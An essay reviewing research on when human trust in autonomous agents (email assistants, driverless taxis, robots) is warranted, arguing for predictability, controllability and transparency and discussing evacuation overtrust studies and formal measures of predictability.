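# Predictability, controllability and transparency as requirements for trusting autonomous agents

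## Autonomous agents, trust and the three requirements

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. People now rely on such agents to book their meetings, drive them across town and fetch things around a building, and many researchers study what would justify that trust. One view is that the justification depends on three properties of the agent: whether people can anticipate what it will do (predictability), change its course (controllability), and see what it is doing and why (transparency). Engineers first called for properties like these in machines that had to work in teams with people. The concept of trust came from psychology and sociology, where it had several competing definitions.

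A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, becomes an agent once someone connects it to tools. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, describe a personal assistant with access to a user's calendar and email. The user asks it to organise a busy week. The assistant has to infer some of her preferences from past weeks and decide which steps it may take alone. Moving a routine appointment may be acceptable, but cancelling an important meeting is not. A driverless taxi is also an agent. The passenger gives a destination, and the car chooses the route, the speed and when to pull out into traffic. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, give the example of a robot that delivers a can of soda. It must plan a path to the refrigerator, avoid obstacles, open the door and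 pick out the right can before its battery runs down.

Autonomy comes in degrees. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring agency by how far a system proceeds without asking for clarification, how persistently it pursues a goal after a first attempt fails, and how rigidly it keeps the same preferences across tasks. Mirsky and colleagues point out that authority can also differ by stage of the work. For example, an assistant might read every message unprompted but need approval before sending one. A claim that someone trusts an agent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the agent may do alone.

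### Relying on a car without trusting it

Suppose the buses have stopped for the night and the only car available to a passenger is driverless. She thinks the technology is half-finished but gets in anyway. She relies on the car because, whatever she believes about it, she acts as if it will work. But she doesn't trust it. Trust means accepting vulnerability to an agent because one expects it to behave in a certain way, and she accepts the risk only because she has no other way home.

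Suppose she now has a choice of transport and picks the driverless car because she expects it to stop at red lights and keep clear of cyclists. This time she trusts it. The car's trustworthiness is its actual capacity to drive that route as she expects, whether or not she rides in it. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) makes the same distinction for programs that write code, treating trust as a human disposition to rely on the system and trustworthiness as whatever in the system justifies relying on it.

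Her trust is warranted if the car's trustworthiness causes it and she would trust the car less if it were not trustworthy. If she trusts the car because of its record on these streets, a bad month there would lower her trust, at least once she heard about it. But if she trusts it because of the soft seats and calm recorded voice, its driving could get much worse without changing her mind, so her trust is unwarranted even on nights when she gets home safely.

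Usage figures are therefore poor evidence of trust. A count of rides, for example, measures reliance. Something similar seems to hold for software. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 410 developers in which even daily users of AI tools accepted few of the initial suggestions.

### Trust as an attitude towards automation

Much of the research on trust in machines goes back to *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. The review covers automation in general, including autopilots, factory controllers and anything we would now call an agent, and starts from cases where people relied on it badly. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in paper mills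 made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The human-factors literature calls overreliance on automation "misuse" and the rejection of useful automation "disuse".

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where there is uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. They distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, using a chain borrowed from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Factors such as workload, self-confidence or the effort of switching the automation on come between trust and reliance, so an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but never find the time to engage it.

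This differs a little from the definition that was most widely used when they wrote, which the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman gave in 1995. Mayer and his co-authors define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". The final phrase is awkward for anyone who holds that trust requires control. On either definition, though, the late-night passenger doesn't trust her car, because she lacks the favourable expectation that both require.

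What the attitude rests on is information about the machine, and Lee and See sort that information into three bases:

- Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past. It includes reliability, predictability and ability. For the taxi, this would be its record of completed trips and of mistakes.
- Process is how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and the operator's goals. A passenger who understands how the car decides to give way has information of this kind.
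- Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether people are using it within that intent. A car designed for city streets has a weaker claim to trust on a mountain track, however good its record in town.

They match these bases to ability, integrity and benevolence, the grounds that Mayer and his co-authors identified for trust between people. The match is loosest for purpose. A machine has no goodwill towards its user, so the designers' intention stands in for benevolence, and the user can only take that intention into account if someone has told her about it.

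People also infer one basis of trust from another. An operator who has seen a controller behave well may infer that its algorithms are sound, and one who knows what its designers intended may guess how it will perform. Trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile. Research on personal relationships, which Lee and See apply to machines, suggests that trust based on understanding someone's motives survives a lapse better than trust based only on a good record.

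This list includes predictability as one part of performance, and a process that the operator can understand is close to what others call transparency. The list does not include control as a basis.

Lee and See want trust to match what the automation can do, which they call calibrated trust. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads to disuse. Trust has good resolution if large differences in capability produce similarly large differences in trust, and it has high specificity if it attaches to particular functions and moments. A user who trusts an email assistant with scheduling but checks its replies to her employer shows functional specificity. A passenger whose trust drops when fog comes down shows temporal specificity. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, applies the same standard to highly automated driving but notes that there is still little research on the psychology of how trust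 becomes calibrated.

### Trust that a contract will hold

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg try to state more exactly what a person trusts an AI system with. They start from a basic definition in sociology, in which one person trusts another when she expects the other to look after her interests and leaves herself open to harm if the other does not. This vulnerability requires risk, meaning that she must regard some outcome as undesirable and think it possible but not certain. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score is vulnerable because a wrong score may end in a default. Someone who already knows the answer is not vulnerable, so Jacovi and his colleagues discount experiments that only ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

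On their account, the purpose of trusting a system is to anticipate how its behaviour will affect the person who trusts it. People can fail to do this, since a user may wrongly believe that a system will behave as intended.

The behaviour that the user hopes to anticipate is the content of a contract, which the paper defines as any explicit or implicit undertaking about what the system will do in a given context. Its example is a classifier that picks between two answers and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, so it seems that nobody should trust it to be correct. Suppose an explanation then shows that it does well on some groups of loan applicants and badly on others. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but the user can now tell which answers to accept, so she has grounds to trust it under a narrower contract. Trust in the taxi also depends on the contract. A passenger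 might trust it to stop at red lights, doubt that it will find the right entrance to the hospital, and have no view on whether its cameras keep her conversation private.

With H for the human, M for the AI model and C for the contract, the definitions run as follows:

- M is trustworthy to C if M is capable of maintaining C.
- H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.
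- H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it. This holds if one could, in theory, change H's trust by changing M's capability to maintain C.

The last definition can also be used as an experiment. Researchers measure how much people trust the system, then handicap it, improve it or replace it with an oracle, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the original trust was warranted. The protocol doesn't specify how long people should spend with the altered system, which presumably matters a great deal. Jacovi and Miller describe methods for testing whether trust is warranted as underdeveloped.

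Astronauts' trust in Robonaut, a humanoid robot that NASA built to assist them, may be a real case of unwarranted trust. For *Autonomous Agents and Human Interpersonal Trust*, Atkinson and Clark (2013) interviewed people who had worked with the robot. The astronauts said they trusted it mainly because it was safe and predictable. The developers said the astronauts had distrusted it until it was made more similar to them by being put in a spacesuit. If the developers are right, a worse robot in the same suit would have won just as much trust. The interviews were informal and the two groups disagree, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence.

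Jacovi and Miller distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic causes of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands the system's true decision process and finds that it matches her prior idea of how such a decision should be made, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. A layman can easily follow a small decision tree, which is a chart of simple tests leading to an answer, but he gains no intrinsic trust from it if he doesn't know how an expert would decide. Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. It can be supported by an expert's opinion, the system's record in use or its results on a test set, and in each case the user is trusting the evaluation. A taxi's good record in a dry, flat city supports trust in that taxi in similar cities, but not necessarily elsewhere.

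The evaluation also has to cover the full deployed system, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools and guardrails. According to *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026), trustworthiness is a property of that whole system. Test results for a language model alone are weak evidence of how an email assistant built on that model will behave once it can delete messages.

Two features of this account can cause confusion. First, Jacovi and Miller keep the word "reliance" for things to which we attribute no intent, such as a stool we expect to hold our weight. Lee and See use it for behaviour, so in their sense the passenger who takes the only car available relies on it, whatever intentions she imagines it to have. Second, Jacovi and Miller exclude trust in the company that built the car, though this must be a common motive among real passengers. They class it as trust between people by proxy,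 and hold that their definition of "warranted" does not apply to it.

### From human-agent teams to three requirements

The idea that people must be able to see, predict and redirect an agent grew out of research on why people and automation work badly together. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that many systems in dangerous, fast-changing settings perform adequately only because resourceful people compensate for uncommunicative and uncooperative machines. They thought investigators, who tended to trace failures in these settings to "human error", had this backwards. They argued that designers should build in two characteristics from the beginning. Observability lets users see what the automated agents are doing and what they will do next, so it already includes prediction. Directability lets users redirect the machines fluently when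 they recognise a need to intervene.

Two years later, Gary Klein and colleagues, including Woods, made predictability a requirement in its own right, as one of ten challenges for making automation a team player. *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making*, a chapter from the US National Academies, restates their position. An agent should be reasonably predictable to its teammates and reasonably able to predict them, and it should not act capriciously or out of their sight. This mutual predictability depends on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that teammates share and keep repairing as they work. The chapter also notes that automation may become harder to predict as it becomes more adaptive. The concern persists in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), which lists unpredictable adaptation and behavioural drift among the problems of language-model agents that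 work with people under weak oversight.

In 2014, Johnson and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the list of ten challenges, summarized these ideas as observability, predictability and directability. Observability means making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and environment, visible to others. Predictability means that others can anticipate one's actions well enough to rely on them when planning their own. Directability means being able to direct others and take direction from them. All three apply in both directions, so the robot must also observe and anticipate the person.

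For support, Johnson and colleagues cite an earlier field study of scientists working with a robot in a desert. The scientists struggled to sort out problems because they could not watch the robot carry out its commands. They were also puzzled by some of its decisions and had no authority over some of its actions. Johnson and colleagues interpret these problems as failures of observability, predictability and directability, respectively, though the original researchers did not use those terms. Like most work in this tradition, the study concerns how well people and machines perform as a team. Showing what makes trust in the machine justified takes a further argument.

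The current terms match the older ones only roughly. Transparency is broader than observability because it covers the agent's reasons as well as its status. Predictability keeps its name, although Johnson and colleagues deliberately included in it the separate question of legibility, or how quickly an agent's behaviour reveals its goal to an observer. Controllability is stricter than directability, which includes suggestions and warnings that may not change what the agent does.

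An agent is predictable if the people concerned can anticipate what it will do and where it will fail. It is controllable if someone can get it to a chosen state, or keep it out of a forbidden one, before it is too late. It is transparent if the people concerned can find out what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next.

None of these requirements is all-or-nothing. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to aim for enough of each to support the joint work, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Too much control can also be a problem. If the email assistant asks for approval before every step, its user keeps full authority over her week but, as Mirsky and colleagues observe of excessive confirmation requests, loses much of the reason for having an assistant.

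## The argument that trust needs prediction and control

Better teamwork is one reason to build machines that people can anticipate, redirect and see into. The further claim, that trusting a machine without these properties is a mistake, often comes with only a brief argument. The Conversation's *Why humans can’t trust AI* (2023), for example, starts from the claims that trust rests on predictability and that AI systems are largely unpredictable and impossible to explain. A longer version has four premises:

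1. Trust in an agent is warranted only if the truster's expectations track how the agent behaves.
2. Expectations about new cases need a model of the agent.
3. Models fail, so the truster needs a way to intervene.
4. Neither the model nor the intervention stays accurate without information about the agent.

If all four are true, trust in an agent is warranted only when the agent is predictable, controllable and transparent. The "model" can be anything from a set of equations to a passenger's rough idea of how her self-driving taxi behaves, as long as it gives its user expectations about new situations. When the taxi approaches a junction she hasn't seen before, she expects it to stop at the red light because she thinks it can recognise traffic lights in general. If the lights are out of order and the taxi doesn't slow down, her model has failed and she will want a way to stop the car. To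 do so in time, she has to notice that the car hasn't detected the junction.

The premises are not equally secure, and the demand for a way to intervene needs the most repair.

### Following a robot that has just got lost

Expectations track an agent's behaviour if they would change when the behaviour changed. People's expectations often don't meet this condition. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire emergency to see whether people would follow a robot that had just performed poorly as a guide.

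Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. The volunteers did not know the study's real purpose. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and in some runs it went into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, lit up in the smoke, pointing them to an exit at the back of the building rather than the signposted door they had come in by.

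All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it lose its way minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up studies, several volunteers saw the robot stop moving and heard an experimenter announce that it had broken down. During the emergency, it pointed others to a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit.

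These results concern the trust people actually have, not the warranted trust that the premise is about. The robot's earlier mistakes made no difference to what the 26 participants did, so if they trusted it, their trust was unwarranted under Jacovi and Miller's test.

It is less clear whether the participants trusted the robot, because people can follow a robot, and so rely on it, without trusting it. Wagner (2021), who worked on the original experiment, writes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that people in emergencies tend to be tense and inattentive, and to react to a robot without considering how well it performs. Some participants may have had no settled expectation of the robot, and others may have thought that the study required them to follow it.

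*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality version meant to exclude this last possibility. The robot first takes participants round a peaceful building, encourages them to wander off and tells them they can leave by any exit they see. In the next building it makes two navigation errors and, after a gunman starts shooting, gives bad advice. In a control condition it switches itself off instead, so the researchers can see what people do without advice. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* gives some support for using virtual reality, since people in a virtual copy of an earlier evacuation study chose similar exits and reported similar trust. Holbrook and colleagues define overtrust as underestimating the harm that could come from following a robot, or the chance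 that its advice is wrong. But they measure it by how much people follow its advice, and people may do that out of panic.

Trust sometimes responds to evidence. According to Georgia Tech, participants in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. People seem able to form expectations that match a robot's performance and then ignore them under pressure. Observing a robot clearly may therefore not be enough to protect people, but this does not refute the premise that trust needs prediction and control.

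### Kant's neighbours

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance. On her account, trusting someone means leaving them able to harm you while counting on their goodwill. She uses the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Similarly, customers who no longer trust other shoppers after a poisoning scare may still rely on the new security guards to frighten poisoners away.

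If she is right, someone who predicted an agent's behaviour perfectly would still only be relying on it, as Kant's neighbours relied on him, and a machine without goodwill could never be properly trusted. *Keep Trusting* describes the resulting dilemma. If trust is purely a matter of evidence, it is hard to distinguish a trustworthy AI system from a merely reliable one, but if trust requires goodwill, "trustworthy AI" seems to be a category error. The paper proposes making the ethical choices involved in designing and using a system part of the idea of trustworthy AI. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* keeps a separate category of moral trust, which involves judging the trustee to be something like a responsible or accountable agent, and argues that we don't need AI that merits it. Chen outlines theories at the other extreme, which require only a high enough probability. On these theories, a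 passenger trusts the taxi once her probability that it will drive safely passes some threshold, and goodwill matters only as evidence that it will.

The premise doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it states a necessary condition for trust and leaves room for other conditions. Baier herself writes that reasonable trust needs good grounds for confidence in the other person's goodwill, and those grounds presumably include how that person behaves.

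But she also allows a weaker standard, that we have no good grounds to expect ill will or indifference. We ask strangers for directions and fall asleep beside them on trains without knowing anything about them. If that is reasonable, trust can be reasonable without expectations based on what the particular person is like. I think the best reply is that we know a good deal about strangers in general, and would stop sleeping on trains if passengers often robbed one another. We have much less experience with a newly released agent, and some of it may be with an earlier version that behaved differently.

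### When a good record is enough

A passenger who wants to know how her taxi will drive in tomorrow's snow has to infer it from what she believes about the car. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue on related grounds against reducing trust to a number. They treat trust as a structure of beliefs and goals, which requires the truster to have a theory of the other party's mind. One advantage of beliefs over a bare probability is that they indicate what should change the estimate. A passenger who believes that the car finds its lane by the painted lines has a reason to worry about snow that a probability of 99 per cent alone would not give her.

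But a good record often seems to be enough for trust. A patient may choose a surgeon because his previous patients did well, with no idea how he thinks. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma's defence of this attitude towards medical AI, which they call computational reliabilism. They hold that doctors can justifiably trust an opaque system on the basis of verification and validation, tests of its robustness, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

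Only one item on that list is a track record. The others help to show whether the surgeon will do as well with new patients, which the record alone can't show. A patient who relies on a surgeon's 200 successful knee operations assumes that her case resembles the earlier ones, and that assumption is a simple model of the surgeon. The record is therefore an objection to requiring a detailed model, but not to the premise.

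### What people infer about a drone

Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, tested whether people use such models when they decide whether to hand over a task. They recruited 400 people online to play a game with a simulated drone. Half of the players believed another person was operating it. The main results come from the other 200, who believed they were dealing with a robot.

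Players began with five search missions. In each, they saw two locations that differed in weather and number of targets, and predicted which one the drone would choose and whether it would succeed. They could then let it decide or give up some of their points to take over. Afterwards they saw the result and rated the drone's capability, its willingness to take risks and their overall trust in it. Next, they played three mapping missions and three fire-fighting missions, in varying order, without seeing the results. Mapping used the same skill as searching, taking pictures in various weather conditions, but the choice was between wide coverage and accuracy. Fire-fighting required a new skill, and the choice was between safe and risky options, as in searching.

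Each player met one of four drones. A capable drone always succeeded in clear weather, 83 per cent of the time in rain and 66 per cent of the time in a thunderstorm. A less capable one succeeded 66 per cent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. The drones also differed in how they chose a location. They all maximised expected utility, meaning that they multiplied the value of each possible outcome by its probability and took the option with the highest total. An outcome of o points had the value

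U(o) = (1 − e^(−αo)) / α

When α is positive, each extra point adds less value than the one before, so the drone makes safe choices, and when α is negative, each extra point adds more, so it makes risky ones. Xie and colleagues set α to 0.8 for the cautious drones and −0.2 for the risk-taking ones.

Players noticed both traits. They rated the capable drones' capability at 0.52 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other drones' at 0.29. Their average ratings for risk-taking were 0.66 for the risk-taking drones and 0.42 for the cautious ones.

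Each of the two beliefs also transferred better to the new task it was relevant to, although the difference for capability was small. Capability ratings shifted by 0.14 when the task changed from searching to mapping, which used the same skill, and by 0.17 when it changed to fire-fighting. Ratings of risk-taking shifted by 0.16 when the task changed to fire-fighting, which again involved a choice about risk, and by 0.22 when it changed to mapping.

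Both beliefs helped to predict whether players handed over control. In a statistical model of that decision, delegation was more likely when players gave a higher capability rating (coefficient 0.94). Perceived risk-taking was associated with less delegation among players who preferred the safer option themselves (−1.80) and more among those who preferred the riskier one (+2.19, after adding an interaction term of 3.99). In the mapping task, the preference in question was for accuracy. Players seem to have wanted a drone that would choose as they would. Dropping perceived risk-taking from the model worsened its fit about as much as dropping all the specific factors and keeping only overall trust. Players who thought they had a human partner reported more trust but were not significantly more likely to delegate.

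The experiment is good evidence that people use something like a model, at least in an online game where they stand to lose only points. It doesn't show whether they need one, or whether their models were accurate enough to warrant the resulting trust. The experiment randomised the drones but not the players' beliefs about them, so some other difference between players could explain part of the link between belief and delegation.

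A track record can give a misleading picture of an agent's capability. The cautious drone with low capability tended to pick safer locations, so it succeeded more often than its skill would suggest. Among players who thought a person was operating it, 52.5 per cent took it for a highly capable but conservative partner, compared with 22.5 per cent of those who thought it was a robot. Its record could have led players to infer that it could fly in rain, which it could not.

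### Predicting the win but not the moves

A grandmaster playing a strong chess engine can be almost certain that he will lose, but he can't say what the engine will play on move 20. If he could predict all its moves, he could play as well as it does. So an agent's results may be easy to predict even though its individual actions are not, and this difference can grow with the agent's skill.

In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* (2017), the philosopher Danks gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which won the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol partly because of a move that no human player would have made. Danks considers such surprises one of the reasons for using an autonomous system. When *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 online workers what it meant to understand an AI system, one expressed a similar view, replying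 that a system that was too predictable would make them wonder what it was for.

However, the grandmaster does have a model of the engine. He believes that it is trying to win and that it is better at chess than he is, which is enough to predict the result. The premise still holds if this counts as a model, and for some purposes predicting success may matter more than predicting actions. But surprises are unusually safe in chess, because the rules limit what the engine can do and no move hurts anyone. An email assistant might succeed every time its user asks it to clear her Thursday, but on one occasion do so by cancelling a meeting with her employer. She needs to predict which methods it will avoid as well as whether it will finish the job.

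### Somebody with a brake

The next step in the argument is that the truster needs a way to intervene, because even a good model will sometimes be wrong. As stated, this is too strong, because a patient under anaesthetic can't intervene in her own operation but may still have good reason to trust the surgeon.

One way to repair the argument is to allow someone other than the trusting person to have control. An anaesthetist can raise the alarm during an operation, and a remote operator might be able to stop a driverless taxi. But the patient or passenger then has to trust these people as well.

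Another is to ask how much the ability to intervene is worth. Suppose an agent fails at a task with probability p, that a failure costs L if nobody stops it, and that a person catches a share c of the failures in time to prevent the cost. The expected loss per task is then

p × (1 − c) × L

If an assistant mishandles one invitation in 100 and its user catches nine out of ten errors, the expected damage is the same as from an unchecked assistant that mishandles one in 1,000. (This ignores the time spent checking, and the harm people do when they override an agent that was right.) Intervention can therefore make up for unreliability, and a very reliable agent may need little of it. But the failure rate is often a guess, particularly for new agents or new conditions. The ability to intervene is useful partly because it limits the damage if that guess is wrong, and it matters most where a single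 failure would be very harmful.

The share of failures that people catch also depends on whether they can predict them. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the view that effective human control of AI requires predictability, along with several warnings that putting a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. For example, an emergency button does little to protect a passenger who doesn't know when to press it.

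The definition from Mayer and his co-authors suggests a tension between trust and control. Someone who could predict everything an agent would do and steer it at every step would have no need to trust it. In *Trust*, a later set of lectures, Baier describes people who trust as willing to give others discretionary powers in matters that concern them. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* attributes a similar account of medical AI to the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which trusting a system means giving it the discretion to answer questions about diagnosis or treatment. A doctor who worked out every answer herself before looking at the system's would not be giving it that discretion.

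The argument requires only enough prediction and control to limit the damage when a model fails. Total prediction and control would make trust pointless, but partial prediction and control leave the agent plenty of room to act and the truster still at considerable risk. People also limit the discretion they give each other. In Baier's example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. He means well, but he has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him.

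In *Trust and control* (2000), Castelfranchi and Falcone conclude that control can either reduce trust or increase it, depending on the circumstances. Control might replace trust. A user who reads and approves every email before her assistant sends it is relying on her own judgement, so she hardly needs to assess the assistant's. But they point out that control can also create trust in the other party by making that party more willing or more effective. It can also make that party less reliable. An employee who knows that her manager will check the accounts may take more care with them, or less if she finds the checks insulting.

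They also distinguish control that aims to prevent violations and mistakes from control that aims to prevent damage after one has occurred. A taxi's speed limiter is the first kind, and an operator who can halt the taxi after a wrong turning is the second. Being watched doesn't make the taxi more willing, so the part of the analysis about willingness applies to its makers and operators, if at all. The rest applies well to the taxi. The limiter makes the car itself more trustworthy on city streets. The operator makes the whole service more trustworthy but doesn't change the car, so a passenger who credits the car with the operator's work will trust an unsupervised car too much if she later rides in one.

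### Knowing what an agent does and knowing why

People's understanding of an agent goes out of date when its makers update the software, when someone gives it new tools or when its surroundings change. People who may have to intervene also need to know what it is doing at that moment. How much information people need therefore depends on how much the agent and its circumstances vary. An assistant whose underlying language model changes every few months needs much closer watching than a thermostat that has worked the same way for ten years.

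Danks argues that strong trust based on predictability alone may be possible only for automatic machines. He trusts his computer because he knows how it will function, including when it will break down, but he trusts his wife because he understands her beliefs, values and personality, even though she sometimes surprises him. An autonomous machine makes its own decisions and can act in ways nobody expected, so people would have to trust it more in the way they trust each other, by understanding why it acts. If this is right, even a complete record of what an agent has done would be the wrong information to give them.

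The premise can accommodate this, since an agent's reasons are also information about the agent. Knowing what an agent will do is also less distinct from knowing why than it seems. Danks's wife doesn't know exactly how he will drive, but she knows the kinds of reasoning he uses at the wheel, so she can presumably expect him to brake for a child in a street where she has never seen him drive. Knowing an agent's reasons is valuable largely because it supports expectations about new cases, which is the purpose of the model in the argument. The drone experiment also gives Danks some support, because players' decisions were affected by their beliefs about the drone's attitude to risk as well as their beliefs about its skill.

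Danks's argument is more of a problem for the idea that people can learn a machine's reasons by watching it. Most drivers who see a ball roll into the road slow down in case a child runs after it. Passengers in a driverless car would expect it to do the same, but it might detect only an obstacle and swerve around the ball without slowing. People interpret each other fairly well because they think in roughly similar ways, but Danks argues that interpreting driverless cars the same way misleads them. He was writing about the cars of 2017 and offers no experiment to support his argument, but the risk he describes exists wherever a machine produces familiar behaviour by an unfamiliar process.

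Information can also raise people's trust in an agent without improving their model of it. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) ran simulated evacuations in which a robot directed people one way while a crowd of computer-controlled figures went another. Participants were more inclined to follow the robot if it gave explanations, even uninformative ones. Wagner reports a virtual experiment in which more people followed a robot that led them all the way to an exit than followed a chain of robots that each pointed them to the next. Evacuees can't learn whether an exit is safe from an uninformative explanation or from being escorted there. Transparency can support warranted trust only if what people learn from it depends on how the agent actually works.

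### An agent that is predictably harmful

Even an agent that met all three requirements might not deserve trust. For example, an email assistant might send a copy of every message to an advertising company at midnight. If its user knows this, can read a log of what it has sent and can switch it off at any time, the assistant is predictable, transparent and controllable, but she would still be foolish to trust it with private messages.

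A defender of the three requirements might answer that full control would let the user stop the copying and keep the assistant. Perhaps it would, but the people who write to her have no such control, and their letters go to the advertisers too. Someone else's control over an agent protects them only if that person cares about their interests. From the advertising company's point of view, the assistant is behaving perfectly. The three requirements don't specify whose interests the agent should serve. Baier's emphasis on goodwill seems right here, even if machines have none, because somebody has to have built or configured the agent with the affected people in mind.

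In The Conversation, the computer scientist Michael Winikoff argues that an autonomous system needs more than good performance before people will trust it. He says it should be able to explain its decisions, people it harms should have recourse, and for some uses its decision-making should take account of human values. He also reports the view that certification and trust require verification, which means using mathematical techniques to guarantee something about a system's decisions. Winikoff calls his prerequisites educated guesses because researchers had not yet run the experiments that would test them. His question is partly psychological, since it concerns what people need before they will trust a system rather than what would justify that trust.

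Explanation overlaps with transparency. Winikoff gives the example of software that assigns rescuers to tasks after a disaster. An order may look odd to a rescuer but be right for the operation as a whole, and the rescuer is unlikely to trust it without knowing the reason. Verification makes an agent more predictable by ruling out certain behaviour in advance. For example, Winikoff mentions a guarantee that a car will never accelerate when it has detected another car directly ahead. This covers the car's decisions but not its sensing, so a passenger would still need evidence that it detects the cars in front of it.

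Control is not on Winikoff's list, and recourse is a different kind of protection. A passenger uses a brake before a crash and claims compensation afterwards. In the expected loss above, compensation does not change the probability of failure or the share of failures caught, but it reduces the loss the victim bears. That may make it sensible for her to use an imperfect system, as Winikoff says, without making the system more trustworthy. Compensation might make the system more trustworthy indirectly, if the threat of paying it leads manufacturers to take more care. But Winikoff warns that legal claims could pit individuals against large multinationals, and suggests instead a form of insurance modelled on New Zealand's accident compensation scheme.

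Only the condition about human values would exclude the assistant with the midnight copies, and it is the hardest condition to state precisely. Winikoff describes a system that looks after an elderly person with dementia who wants to go for a walk but can't safely go alone. The system could open the door, keep it shut or tell someone. He suggests that safety may outweigh autonomy here and that informing a carer or relative might be acceptable, though privacy may limit whom the system should tell. A family could predict, override and monitor a system that always kept the door shut just as easily as one that called a daughter to join the walk.

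## What predictability means and how it is measured

An agent's actions, their outcomes and the agent's failures are separate things to predict, and different people need to predict different ones. A family whose care system always keeps the front door shut knows what the system will do tonight, but not whether their father will accept it or spend the evening trying to get out of a window. A cyclist needs to know where the driverless taxi beside her will be in two seconds. The taxi's passenger mostly wants to know whether she will arrive, and a remote operator watching 20 taxis wants to know which one is about to fail.

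Some aspects of an agent's behavior can be easy to predict while others are hard. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a classifier that puts the same label on everything. If it labels every photo "cat", its next output is certain, but predicting its mistakes requires working out which photos don't show cats, which is the task the classifier was supposed to do. With a chess engine that beats a grandmaster, the result is easier to predict than the individual moves.

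### Determinism, consistency and reliability

A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances, but this is little help to an observer who can't see the circumstances in enough detail or can't do the calculation. A self-driving taxi's software might respond identically to identical camera images, but no two drives produce identical images. Chance doesn't rule out prediction. A casino can't predict the next number on a roulette wheel, but it can forecast its yearly takings quite well.

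Language-model agents are also hard to make deterministic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks repeatedly with the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, at zero wherever the model allowed it. Results still varied between runs. The researchers mention rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers as possible causes.

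An agent is consistent if it gets the same result each time it repeats the same task. Suppose an assistant always books trains correctly and always gets hotels wrong. Its user will soon learn to book her own hotels, so consistency makes the assistant predictable to her, though not to a new user. If it instead got half of all bookings wrong at random, even after years of use she would know only how often it fails, not which bookings it will get wrong.

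Reliability, in the classical engineering sense, is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. An unreliable system can still be predictable, like a car that never starts. A very reliable agent is also predictable, at least in whether it will succeed, because a prediction of success will nearly always be correct. Between these extremes, an agent's reliability is a poor guide to its predictability. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They argue that the classical definition assumes a known range of tasks and an agreed meaning of failure, and that language-model agents so far have neither.

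### The lowest loss within a budget

How predictable an agent is depends on who is predicting and what they have to work with. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this into its definition. An agent's unpredictability, Q, is the lowest expected loss that any predictor within a given budget achieves:

Q(p, H, F_b) = min E[ S( p̂(V | H), v ) ], with the minimum taken over all predictors p̂ in F_b

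The terms mean the following:

- V is the "validity" of the outcome, which can be any measurable indicator that somebody cares about, such as safe arrival, fairness or energy use. The value that actually occurs is v, and p is the true probability of each value.
- H is the history up to the moment of prediction. It contains the tasks, systems and users so far, along with earlier outputs and results. The prediction can concern the current task or one far in the future.
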